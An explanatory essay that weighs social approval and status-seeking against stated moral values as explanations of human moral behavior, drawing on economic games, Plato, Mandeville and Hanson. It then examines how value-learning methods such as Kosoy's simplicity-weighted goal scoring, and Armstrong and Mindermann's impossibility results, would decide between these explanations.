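# Social approval and status-seeking as simple explanations of human moral behavior

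## The claim that people act morally for approval

People who give to charity, keep promises or tell an awkward truth usually explain that they care about others, fairness or honesty. The moral aims and principles that people profess in this way are their stated moral values. Since antiquity, some philosophers have argued instead that people behave well because they want others to think well of them, an explanation that psychologists and economists later took up. Part of its appeal is its simplicity, since a single desire for approval or rank would account for charity, courage and good manners without a separate motive for each.

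### One donation and its motives

In *More than just your name*, Chapman, Valenzuela and Vohs (2024) asked 313 Americans to imagine someone called Jordan giving $10 or $100 through the donation site GoFundMe to a restaurant in financial trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jordan could give anonymously or under a real name. Some participants read that Jordan chose the real name, and others read that Jordan stayed anonymous.

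Participants then rated Jordan's motives from 1 to 7. Showing off or impressing others scored 3.62 on average for the named gift and 1.55 for the anonymous one. Encouraging others to donate also scored higher for the named gift, at 4.82 against 4.19. Participants therefore took the visible name as evidence of both a selfish motive and a generous one, though it raised the selfish rating much more. These are guesses about an imaginary donor, so they show how people interpret motives, not what motives donors have. In a separate count of real donations on the site, Chapman and colleagues found that about 71% of donors gave publicly, which is consistent with both vanity and a wish to rally support.

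Jordan's motives are also unclear if the gift is anonymous. Jordan may be concerned for the restaurant, but may equally want to feel like a generous person.

### Approval, reputation, status and self-image

"Wanting to look good" covers at least four different things, and each would lead Jordan to act differently.

Social approval is other people's favorable attitude toward a person or their actions. If Jordan wants approval for a gift, it can come from strangers who will never meet Jordan again, as long as they learn of the gift and like it.

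Reputation is what others believe about a person's character, as it affects how they treat that person. It lasts beyond the moment, and *Stories in Action* explains that it lets people act on someone's track record without having seen the conduct themselves. The information spreads mostly through gossip. If Jordan wants a good reputation, the gift needs Jordan's name on it, and the news has to reach people who might later hire Jordan or lend Jordan money. The economist Tobias Regner distinguished approval of an act from personal reputation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *What's Behind Image?* (Regner, 2021). In one condition, an observer learns how much a participant gave but cannot tell which participant it was, which leaves room only for approval of the act. In another, the observer also learns the giver's cubicle number and may see the giver walk up to collect the money, which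 makes a personal reputation possible.

Status is a person's rank in others' eyes, so it depends on comparison. A donor who wants status tries to give more than the others, and gains little from a $100 gift if everyone gives $100. People can reach high rank through prestige or dominance. Prestige, a theory Henrich and Gil-White set out in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), comes from people deferring freely to those whose skill or knowledge they want to copy. Dominance rests on fear. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues had groups of strangers work on a task together and found that both strategies brought influence, but that group members did not much like those who used dominance. A person can therefore gain status while losing approval, for example by publicly shaming an opponent over a moral failing, a tactic that *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* classes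 as dominance. In a September 2026 review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, Tracy and Witkower still treat prestige and dominance as largely independent routes to rank.

Self-image is a person's own view of what kind of person they are, so it doesn't depend on an audience. Economists call the pleasure of doing one's part "warm glow", and Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, point out that it can come from looking good to others or to oneself. If self-image drives Jordan, Jordan will give in secret, but may also welcome any excuse that makes refusing feel innocent.

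Several competing hypotheses could explain why a person acts morally. A person with the approval-only goal acts morally only to gain the approval of actual observers. A person with the moral goal aims at what their stated moral values describe, and a person with the mixed goal cares about both. People may also act morally because they want a good self-image, which is easy to mistake for the moral goal because both can motivate people when no one is watching.

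### Origin, training and aim

Arguments that morality is "really about" approval or status often run three claims together.

One version of the claim is that reputation explains why moral dispositions evolved. *Multiple Reputations* describes an approach that treats cooperation as a market, in which individuals look for the best partners they can get and compete for them by signaling traits that others value. Kind and reliable ancestors could have done well in such a market and left more descendants, but it does not follow that their descendants are kind in order to find partners. Similarly, hunger evolved because eating keeps animals alive long enough to breed, but a hungry person simply wants food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates biological altruism, which raises the reproductive success of others and requires no motive, from psychological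 altruism, which means caring about others' welfare and helping them for their own sake. The evolutionary pressures that explain the biological kind may also explain how real caring emerged.

Another claim is that approval during childhood trains a person's values. Parents praise a child for sharing and frown when the child grabs, and twenty years later the adult shares even when nobody is looking. Praise caused the habit, but the adult may now care about the people they share with. Because the same upbringing could also have produced an adult who strongly wants praise and cares about little else, the fact that approval trained someone's values does not establish what motivates them now.

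The remaining claim is that a person does good deeds as a means to approval, and would stop if the approval stopped or if something easier earned as much of it. The other two claims could be entirely true of someone who has never done a kind act for praise.

### From the ring of Gyges to *The Status Game*

The claim that people act morally to gain approval is very old. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues for it so that Socrates will have to answer it. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and seize the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal and kill as they pleased, which would prove that people are just only under compulsion.

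The ring has two weaknesses as a test of whether people act morally only for approval. Glaucon assumes the result, since nobody has run the experiment. An invisible man also escapes prison as well as blame, so his crimes might show only that he used to fear the law. Plato did not accept Glaucon's conclusion. Case (2022) notes in *Why be Moral?* that Plato thought a person should do right even with the ring.

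In his second and better thought experiment, Glaucon imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked until he dies. The man must have a bad reputation because if he seems just, people will honor him, and "then we shall not know whether he is just for the sake of justice". Jordan's donation raises the same problem about 2,400 years later, since we cannot tell from a person's conduct whether they want to be good or to be thought good when the two go together.

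Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733), an Anglo-Dutch physician, turned Glaucon's challenge into a theory of society. In *The Fable of the Bees* he argued that early lawgivers had no material reward large enough to make people restrain their appetites, so they used flattery, praising those who served the public and comparing the rest to animals. He called moral virtues "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride". He cited dueling, in which men risk death to avoid a reputation for cowardice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* describes two complications. First, Mandeville later proposed that people overvalue themselves, half know it, and seek applause to quiet the doubt, which makes approval a means to a good self-image. Second, he explained the rescue of a baby from a fire as an escape from the rescuer's own pain at seeing it burn, an egoist explanation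 that does not involve approval. His contemporary Joseph Butler objected that whether pity is satisfied depends on how the other person fares, so calling it self-love merely renames it.

In the modern version of this claim, people do not know their own motives. Simler and Hanson (2017) argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* that human brains evolved to get ahead socially, often by devious means, and that people benefit from not knowing this because ignorance helps them pretend otherwise. Hanson's blog essay *Dreamtime Social Games* gives an example of the evidence he relies on. People say they choose doctors for better health and lawyers to win cases, yet they choose by institutional prestige, and hardly anyone publishes the track records that would let them choose by results. This mismatch supports his view, though scarce or unreliable data could explain some of it. The book is also milder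 than its reputation, since it says that charities and hospitals serve covert agendas "alongside their official ones", which means their goals are mixed.

The journalist Will Storr goes further in *The Status Game*. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says status is central to who people are and describes dominance, competence and virtue as three games in which they pursue it. Like Simler and Hanson, he holds that people hide this pursuit from themselves because they make a better impression when they sincerely deny wanting status.

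Self-deception of this kind is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a man's admission that he seeks status and his denial would both confirm the theory, neither is evidence, so the case has to rest on what people do.

### Why value learning raises the question

Some artificial intelligence researchers have a practical reason to care about the answer. Nobody has managed to write down everything people want in a form that a machine could safely pursue. In value learning, an AI system instead infers what people want from their behavior, words or ratings, and pursues that. The system compares candidate goals by how well each accounts for the conduct it has observed, and when several fit about equally well, it favors the simplest (a later section gives the scoring formula). Much of that conduct took place in front of other people, where someone who wanted only approval would act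 the same way as someone with a moral goal. A system that concluded Jordan wanted only approval would serve Jordan well as long as helping the restaurant also meant looking generous. If Jordan could no longer do both, the system would protect Jordan's image and let the restaurant close, which would be a mistake unless approval really is all Jordan wants.

### The dictator game and the public goods game

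Economists study these motives with small games played for real money. In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with another. In Regner's version, the dictator splits €20 in whole euros, and the participants know they will play only once. Because the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, a dictator who gives anything away must have some motive besides money.

Grossman and Levy use a variant with a charity as the recipient. The dictator and the charity each start with $2, and every dollar the dictator gives reduces the experimenter's payment to the charity by a dollar, so the charity ends up with the same amount whatever the dictator does. Someone who cares only about what the charity receives has no reason to give, which leaves warm glow as the likely motive. This inference is a little hasty, because some people's moral views concern duties as well as results,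 and they may give because they believe everyone ought to contribute a share.

The public goods game sets private gain against the good of a group. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m*, a number greater than 1 and smaller than *n*, and divides it equally. Player *i* ends with

*e* − *c*ᵢ + (*m*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

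If four players have $20 each and the multiplier is 2, every dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to each player, so the contributor loses 50 cents on it while the group gains a dollar. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $40. If nobody contributes, each keeps $20. A player who holds back while the other three contribute everything leaves with $50, and the others get $30. When the same group plays repeatedly and sees who gave what, a good reputation can earn a player more money, because others may stop contributing alongside a known free rider. Players in a single anonymous round don't have this financial reason to contribute.

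### What would tell the hypotheses apart

Researchers can vary four features of such situations.

- Secrecy. If nobody can ever learn of a costly good deed, the approval-only goal gives no reason to do it. The moral goal gives as much reason as before, and the mixed goal gives less than it would in public but still some. The person has to believe in the secrecy, and conduct that survives it may still serve self-image.

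- The chance of an excuse. Regner tells some dictators that a computer may, with a probability of 50%, replace their choice with a random one, and that the recipient will never find out which happened. A choice counts only when the computer leaves it alone, so a dictator who cares purely about who ends up with what should choose as before. For self-image, theory points both ways, as Regner and Matthey (2021), in *Actions and the Self*, explain. People might give more, because a generous choice still flatters them and they pay for it only half the time. Or they might give less, because the computer lets them off the hook. An excuse that others can see also deflects blame, so it isolates self-image only when the choice is private.

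- The cost of acting well. A higher price discourages good deeds under every hypothesis, so price alone separates nothing. Combined with visibility it does, because a costly signal can do more for a reputation than a cheap one. A reputation seeker may accept a high price in public and refuse a small one in private. For someone with a mixed goal, the sums that the person will pay for praise alone and for unseen good alone give an estimate of the two weights.

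- Disagreement between conscience and audience. Here the hypotheses predict opposite acts, where the other tests mostly predict different amounts. Suppose that a crowd demands punishment for someone whom Jordan believes to be innocent. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* takes up a neighboring worry, that people punish without checking the facts because an outraged audience will reward them. Under the approval-only goal Jordan joins in. Under the moral goal Jordan refuses and takes the abuse.

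A defender of the approval theory can reply to the last test by saying that Jordan wanted approval from some other audience, such as a few dissenting friends, or posterity. Mandeville himself thought that people want admiration from "all future Ages", in a passage that Douglass quotes. Friends who will hear of the refusal are actual observers, so a careful test has to rule them out. But if imagined admirers such as posterity also count, then even someone who acts alone on conscience has an audience, and no conduct could count against the theory. The approval-only goal, as defined here, therefore covers only actual observers.

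## How a simplicity-weighted method scores a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a method of value learning first called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). Kosoy renamed it Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and later Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" refers to the aim of pursuing the same goals as the person, but much more effectively.

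The system would first work out which programs the physical world is running, counting a human mind as one of them. It would then look for agents among those programs and identify its own precursors, the agents that could have prevented the system from existing by acting differently. It would set aside any precursors that are not human, infer what the remaining ones want, and act on that. It would infer the goal each person had before the system existed, so it would gain nothing by changing the person's mind afterwards. In 2023, Kosoy described the method as still informal.

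Only the inference of the goal is relevant to whether people act morally for approval. The formula for scoring a goal combines a measure of skill with a penalty for length.

### Skill, measured in bits

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. If Jordan, the donor in the GoFundMe example, receives ten requests for money and answers each with yes or no, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. To measure how well Jordan does by some goal, the method compares Jordan's policy with policies drawn at random. This requires a prior, which sets how likely each policy is to be drawn. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which a fair coin toss decides every answer.

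The skill measure *g* is how rare it is, in bits, for a random policy to do at least as well as the agent:

*g*(*G*|*U*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(*G*)]

*G* is the agent and π is a policy drawn from the prior. *U* is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *U*(π) is the average utility π would bring across the worlds the agent might be in. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, give the same definition in terms of a loss the agent wants to keep small, so their inequality points the other way.

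Suppose the goal is to say yes as often as possible. If Jordan says yes to all ten requests, only one policy in 1,024 does as well, so *g* is 10 bits. If Jordan says yes nine times, 11 of the 1,024 policies do at least as well, and *g* falls to about 6.5 bits. With five yeses, *g* is about 0.7 bits, because most policies do at least as well. A person can therefore say no occasionally and still get most of the credit. If the goal is instead to keep as much money as possible, always saying yes gives a *g* of 0 bits, because every policy does at least as well.

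A high *g* means only that random choices would rarely serve the goal as well. The word "skill" is slightly misleading here, because saying yes ten times requires no special ability.

Kosoy and Appel also let a utility function refer to the agent who holds it. "Maximize my own happiness" is then a different goal from "maximize Alice's happiness", even when Alice is the agent. The approval-only goal needs this feature because a person with that goal wants to receive other people's approval, and doesn't care how much approval there is in the world.

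### The charge for length

Skill alone cannot identify a person's goal, because anyone can write a goal to fit past conduct. If Jordan gives to a restaurant on Monday, a food bank on Tuesday and a school on Friday, then Jordan is perfectly skilled at the goal of making exactly those gifts. The goal "give to whoever is short of money" accounts for the same gifts in fewer words than a list of them, and it also applies to next week.

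Kosoy's method expresses this preference for short goals through the description length *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies *U*. Before looking at any conduct, it gives each goal a weight of 2^(−*K*(*U*)), so every additional bit of length halves the weight. It then multiplies by 2^*g*:

Pr[*U*] ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) × 2^(*g*(*G*|*U*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all candidate goals turns the products into probabilities. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a subtraction, and each goal has a score in bits:

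score = *g*(*G*|*U*) − *K*(*U*)

A goal scores well if the skill it accounts for exceeds its length.

The factor 2^*g* replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The likelihood would be the probability of Jordan's conduct if Jordan had goal *U*, and calculating it would require a theory of how people with that goal behave, including their mistakes. Kosoy's formula replaces that theory with the assumption that people are good at getting what they want, so each extra bit of skill makes a goal twice as credible.

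### Approval against morality in numbers

Nobody has measured *K* or *g* for a human goal, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a system has a long record of Jordan's conduct and compares two candidate goals.

- The approval-only goal takes 200 bits to describe. Jordan's skill at it is 1,050 bits, so it scores 850.
- The moral goal takes 260 bits, because it has to specify things like fairness and honesty. Jordan's skill at it is 1,100 bits, so it scores 840.

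The moral goal accounts for more of Jordan's conduct, by 50 bits of skill, but it is 60 bits longer, so the approval-only goal scores 10 bits better. That difference corresponds to odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If these were the only candidates, the system would assign a probability of about 99.9% to Jordan wanting nothing but approval.

Now suppose the system learns of good deeds Jordan did in secret, and these raise the moral goal's *g* by 20 bits without changing the other goal's *g*. The moral goal now scores 860 and is favored by 1,024 to 1. Under a coin-toss prior, twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to produce those 20 bits.

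Odds this lopsided depend on conventions as well as on evidence. One such convention is the programming language in which the system measures length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a program's lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A language with a built-in term for approval could easily shorten the approval-only goal by 10 bits, and one with a built-in term for fairness could do the same for its rival. More evidence can outweigh this effect, because *g* can keep growing with the record while *K* stays fixed, but the new evidence has to raise one goal's *g* more than the other's. For example, another thousand good deeds in public might raise both equally.

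The formula's one-for-one trade between skill and length is another convention. If each bit of skill counted for more than 1.2 bits of length, the moral goal would score higher on the original numbers, because its 50 extra bits of skill would outweigh its 60 extra bits of length. A system's designers could try to find the right rate by testing the method on simple agents whose goals they already know, but a rate that works for simple agents may not work for people.

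A policy also covers situations that never arose, which a record of conduct leaves out. Kosoy raises this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and hopes to solve it by having the system identify the program that produces the person's conduct. The system could then calculate what Jordan would do with Gyges's ring. If it can't identify the program, it has only the recorded occasions to work from, and people who do good in secret tend to leave few records of it.

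### Doing exactly what this brain does

The formula ranks every goal that a program can specify, not just recognizably human ones like the two candidates so far. One goal that causes a serious problem is the utility function that equals 1 if the agent acts exactly as Jordan's brain would and 0 otherwise. Jordan achieves this goal perfectly by construction. A system that adopted it would learn nothing about whether Jordan cares about approval or morality, and would have no reason to improve on Jordan's mistakes, since its goal includes copying them.

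The length penalty seems to solve the problem because specifying a brain takes an enormous number of bits, but whether it does depends on the prior over policies.

Under the uniform prior, the method fails if the record is long enough. Suppose the shortest description of Jordan's brain takes *B* bits and the record contains *T* yes-or-no choices. A coin-tosser matches all of them with probability 2^(−*T*), so the copying goal has a *g* of *T* bits and a score of about *T* − *B*. This score rises by one bit with every choice and becomes positive once *T* exceeds *B*. The scores of ordinary goals rise more slowly because those goals leave some choices unexplained, so the copying goal eventually outscores them.

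Suppose that *B* is a million bits, which is far too low for a real brain, and that the approval-only goal earns 0.6 bits per choice. After a million choices, the copying goal scores 0 and the approval-only goal scores about 600,000. The scores are equal at roughly 2.5 million choices. After 3 million, the copying goal leads by 2,000,000 to 1,799,800, and no goal that explains only part of the conduct can catch up later. The copying goal wins because a brain is a compact source of a great many actions. A plain list of the actions would not have this advantage, because each listed choice would add one bit to both *K* and *g*.

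Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior over policies instead. This gives a policy a probability of about 2 to the power of minus its description length, so the draw favors policies that short programs can produce. The chance of drawing Jordan's exact policy is about 2^(−*B*), however long the record is. The copying goal's *g* therefore stops growing at about *B* bits. The goal itself is also about *B* bits long, plus a few for the instruction to copy, so its score is about zero.

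The same reasoning limits *g* for every goal. A random draw can always produce Jordan's own policy, so the chance of drawing a policy at least as good is never below about 2^(−*B*), and *g* can never exceed *B* by more than a small constant. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy interprets a related measure as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

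A simplicity prior also changes what counts as evidence. Twenty secret gifts score 20 bits when compared with a coin-tosser's choices. They score fewer under a simplicity prior, because the short rule "give whenever anyone asks" produces all of them and the prior makes that rule fairly likely. Jordan would score more bits by giving in secret when it helps and refusing when it doesn't, because few short rules would do as well.

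### Why computing time has to cost something

The simplicity prior removes the copying goal, but it also limits how high any goal can score. For any goal *U*, a short program can list every possible policy, calculate how well each would do by *U*, and follow the best one. The program needs *K*(*U*) bits for the goal and *W* more for the search routine and a model of the world in which to plan. It does at least as well by *U* as any human being. The chance of drawing a policy as good as Jordan's is therefore at least about 2^(−(*K*(*U*) + *W*)), so *g* is at most about *K*(*U*) + *W*. A goal's score is *g* minus *K*(*U*), so no goal can score more than about *W*.

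If the model of the world is short, *W* is small and every goal scores close to zero or below, including the goals people actually have. Even if *W* is large, the approval-only goal and the moral goal have the same maximum score, so the system would have little basis for choosing between them if a person scored near that maximum on both.

The difficulty arises because the search program uses computing power that no person has. For 300 yes-or-no choices, it would have to compare 2³⁰⁰ sets of answers, a number with about 90 digits. A prior that penalizes policies for running time and memory as well as length makes such a program extremely unlikely to be drawn. A person is then compared with policies that a real machine or brain could run, and someone who does well by a simple goal can again show far more bits of skill than it takes to describe the goal. Kosoy expects the theory to need priors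 of this kind. An alternative is to average utility over a range of possible worlds so rich that no program can find the best policy, but a working system would have to approximate that range anyway.

*K*(*U*) has a similar practical problem, because no program can calculate shortest descriptions in general. A real system would have to estimate them, and its estimates could easily be wrong by more than the 10 bits that decided Jordan's case.

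### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more basic objection to inferring goals from conduct. People make mistakes, so their conduct depends on both what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process of turning wants into actions a planner, a function that takes a reward function (a utility function that scores each action in each situation) and returns a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

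Conduct alone provably places no limit on what the reward function could be. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. Jordan's gifts therefore fit a competent person who wants to help, a person who wants to do harm but gets everything backwards, and a person who wants nothing and gives by reflex. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what Jordan would do in every situation, including secret ones. Seeing how Jordan acts with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, would therefore not help an observer who assumed nothing about Jordan's competence.

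Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under at least one reward function that fits the person's behavior. Regret is the gap between the best result available for a goal and the result an action brings.

The natural reply is that wanting harm and getting it backwards is a contrived explanation, and that a preference for simple explanations should eliminate it. Their second result is that it does not. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's conduct contains enough information to produce the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come within a constant of that minimum:

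- a planner that always returns the person's policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner picks the lowest reward and the person's own actions are the ones that score lowest.

The reward function in the second pair is the brain-copying goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible pair produces another pair that is longer by at most a small constant. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who competently pursues justice from one who incompetently pursues injustice. Penalizing computing time does not rule out the absurd pairs either, since they run about as fast as the policy does.

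These results hold for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a list. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because a true account of a person's irrationality would need so much detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such effect. The conjecture is plausible, but their case doesn't depend on it, because the mirror-image result shows that simplicity cannot recover even the sign of a person's goal.

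### What the assumption of skill adds

Kosoy disputes the conclusion that behavior cannot reveal goals. Her formula measures how good the person is at achieving each goal, with no separate planner that could explain away any amount of error. The absurd explanations do badly on this measure. The table continues the invented example, with a simplicity prior and a brain that takes a million bits to describe.

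| Candidate goal | Length *K* | Skill *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 200 | 1,050 | 850 |
| Moral | 260 | 1,100 | 840 |
| No preference between any outcomes | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Do exactly what this brain does | 1,000,010 | 1,000,000 | −10 |
| The moral goal reversed | 262 | about 0 | about −262 |

If nothing matters to an agent, every policy does equally well, so *g* is zero. If Jordan is extraordinarily good at the moral goal, nearly every random policy does at least as well as Jordan's at the opposite goal, so *g* for the opposite goal is close to zero. This improves on a plain preference for simplicity, which ranks the moral goal and its opposite equally.

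It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, however. They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act that cannot be learned from observation. The assumption of skill is one of these. Kosoy defends it by arguing that calling an AI system "good" or "safe" for people already presupposes that people have fairly well-defined values. She compares such values to the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though it has no exact definition, since nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun.

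That defense supports the view that people have goals, but it gives less support to the view that they are good at achieving the goals they care about most. The choice between approval and morality depends on the second view. Someone who wants approval gets constant practice and quick correction, because other people react within seconds. Someone who wants to relieve poverty in a distant country may never learn whether a donation helped. Suppose that Jordan sincerely wants to help but chooses charities by their brochures. Jordan will be much better at looking generous than at helping, and the formula will count that difference in favor of the approval-only goal. Hanson's evidence that people choose doctors by prestige instead of results has the same weakness, because it could show either that patients don't mainly want health or that they are bad at judging doctors. Armstrong and Mindermann,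 discussing economists who infer preferences from choices, make the point that failing to achieve a goal does not show that a person wanted to fail.

The same action can also fit different goals depending on what the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls a bet from Bob. Only four tens would beat her. Alice may want the money and reason from the odds that Bob probably doesn't have them. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he does. These goals are opposites, but each explains the call when paired with the corresponding belief about Bob's cards. Similarly, Jordan's secret gift also fits the approval-only goal if Jordan expected the news to leak. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to infer the person's beliefs along with the goal, but starts with the easier case in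 which the beliefs are known.

It also contains a conjecture that a perfectly skilled agent's conduct would determine its goal almost uniquely. In a comment thread under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepted a reader's objection that the conjecture is false as stated. Two goals can agree about everything that follows from the agent's actual choices but differ about the consequences of an action the agent never takes. The agent's conduct is then ideal for both goals. For example, if Jordan would never humiliate a rival in any circumstances, we can't tell from Jordan's conduct how bad Jordan thinks the consequences would be, only that they seem bad enough to deter Jordan. Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture may be true.

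Even an exact theorem about perfect agents would not fully cover human beings. Kosoy points out that a person's goal becomes fully clear only as their skill approaches infinity, when they would need no help. At ordinary levels of skill, the system might pursue a slightly wrong goal so effectively that the harm outweighs the benefit of its help. A system that pursued approval on behalf of someone who wanted to be good would be making this kind of error.

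Kosoy doesn't restrict "policy" to outward behavior, which could reduce these ambiguities. Kosoy suspects that a mature version of the theory would also treat some of a person's inner mental life as input and output. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly suggest that Alice's algorithm might contain either a step that estimates the odds from the cards or one that reads Bob's manner. An observer who could see which step it contained would know what she wanted. But the observer would still have to know what the steps mean, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a program with labeled variables.

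### Other ways to measure a goal

Kosoy's method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behavior. The first versions, from 2000 and 2004, searched for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms its alternatives. A widely used later version, by Brian Ziebart and others, assumes that people choose each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually take the best option, sometimes a slightly worse one, and rarely a terrible one.

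This gives the method a true likelihood, which Kosoy's formula lacks, but requires assuming that errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are often systematic. Suppose a shy employee wants to defend a colleague at meetings but loses courage every time. Anyone using a model that allows only for random errors will soon conclude that the employee doesn't care about the colleague. Kosoy's *g* would lead to the same conclusion, since silence serves the goal of defending the colleague no better than chance.

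*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) uses the same mathematics to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, considers the most random policies that reach a certain average utility under a given utility function. It takes the one that best predicts the agent's actions and calculates how much better that policy predicts them than chance does. Suppose Jordan says yes to 90 requests out of 100. For the goal of saying yes, the best predictor says yes with probability 0.9 and beats a coin toss by about 0.53 bits per request, or 53 bits in all. Kosoy's *g* under the coin-toss prior is about 56 bits, so the two measures nearly agree here.

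The two methods differ in how they treat complicated goals. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues' method searches for the one that predicts best and does not penalize longer descriptions. If the search included the brain-copying goal, no other goal could predict better, so the researcher has to exclude such goals by choosing the candidates in advance. Someone who used this method to compare only the approval-only goal and the moral goal would choose whichever predicted better, and the approval-only goal would get no advantage from its shorter description.

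More recent work mostly measures the goals of language models, but some of it addresses the problem of well-meaning people who are bad at helping. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. On a scale like this, a clumsy Jordan who tries hard to help would count as fully directed at helping. But the method requires a separate test of each relevant ability, and nobody has such a test for the ability to do good.

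*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why the correction matters. It compares a language-model agent's moves on grid puzzles with the best possible moves. The agent chose the best moves less often when the grid was larger, there were more obstacles or the goal was farther away. Its assigned goal never changed, so treating every poor move as a sign of weaker motivation would confuse the difficulty of the puzzle with the agent's motivation.

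Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They examine tests based on behavior and tests based on a system's internal mechanisms, and conclude that both depend on the researcher's assumptions. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Kosoy's formula does depend on the researcher's choices, including the prior over policies, the programming language and the exchange rate between skill and length. Some conclusions hold under any reasonable set of choices, such as that Jordan is not trying to do harm, but a 10-bit lead for approval over morality could disappear under a different reasonable set.

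## Whether approval is a simpler goal than morality

In the invented scores for Jordan, the approval-only goal took 200 bits to describe and the moral goal took 260, and that difference decided the first comparison. Whether approval really takes fewer bits to describe than morality depends on what each description has to contain.

### Pointing to norms instead of listing them

Suppose Jordan's moral goal is a list of norms, such as sharing food, keeping promises and returning borrowed things. A program that specifies this goal has to contain every norm on the list. A program for the approval-only goal needs only an instruction to work out how the people around Jordan regard what Jordan does, because those people already know the norms. The description length *K*(*U*) includes that instruction but not what those people know.

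The goal of winning approval can stay the same in places with different norms. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) cites cross-cultural data in which 48 of 80 societies prescribe revenge. A person who wants only approval would avenge an insult in those societies and might let it pass in the other 32, whereas a person following a list of moral rules would need a different rule in each place.

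A desire for status can work the same way. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) found that status helped men's reproductive success about equally whether it came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. A man who wanted whatever his neighbors admired could have pursued any of these.

### Counting the bits

Whether a pointer to approval is shorter than a list of norms can depend on how many societies they must cover. As an invented example, suppose each society has 20 norms that take 5 bits each, and the pointer takes 150 bits in any society. The list for one society takes 100 bits, which is 50 fewer than the pointer. The lists for ten societies with no norms in common take 1,000 bits, while the pointer still takes 150.

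Real societies do share some norms. Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. These judgments were uniformly favorable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies. If seven of the 20 norms are the same everywhere, a system has to list those seven only once.

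| Societies | Separate lists | Lists with seven shared norms | Pointer to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 165 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 685 | 150 |

The ten societies would have to share 19 of their 20 norms before the lists, at 145 bits, became shorter than the pointer.

However, the system's designers choose whether to pool societies. Kosoy's formula scores one person at a time. If the designers applied it separately to ten people in ten societies, the 100-bit list would be shorter than the 150-bit pointer every time. The pointer is much shorter only if the system looks for one goal that all ten people share and counts its length once. Looking for a shared goal is reasonable because people resemble one another, but it assumes that a single motive explains them all, which is a large part of what advocates of the approval theory need to prove.

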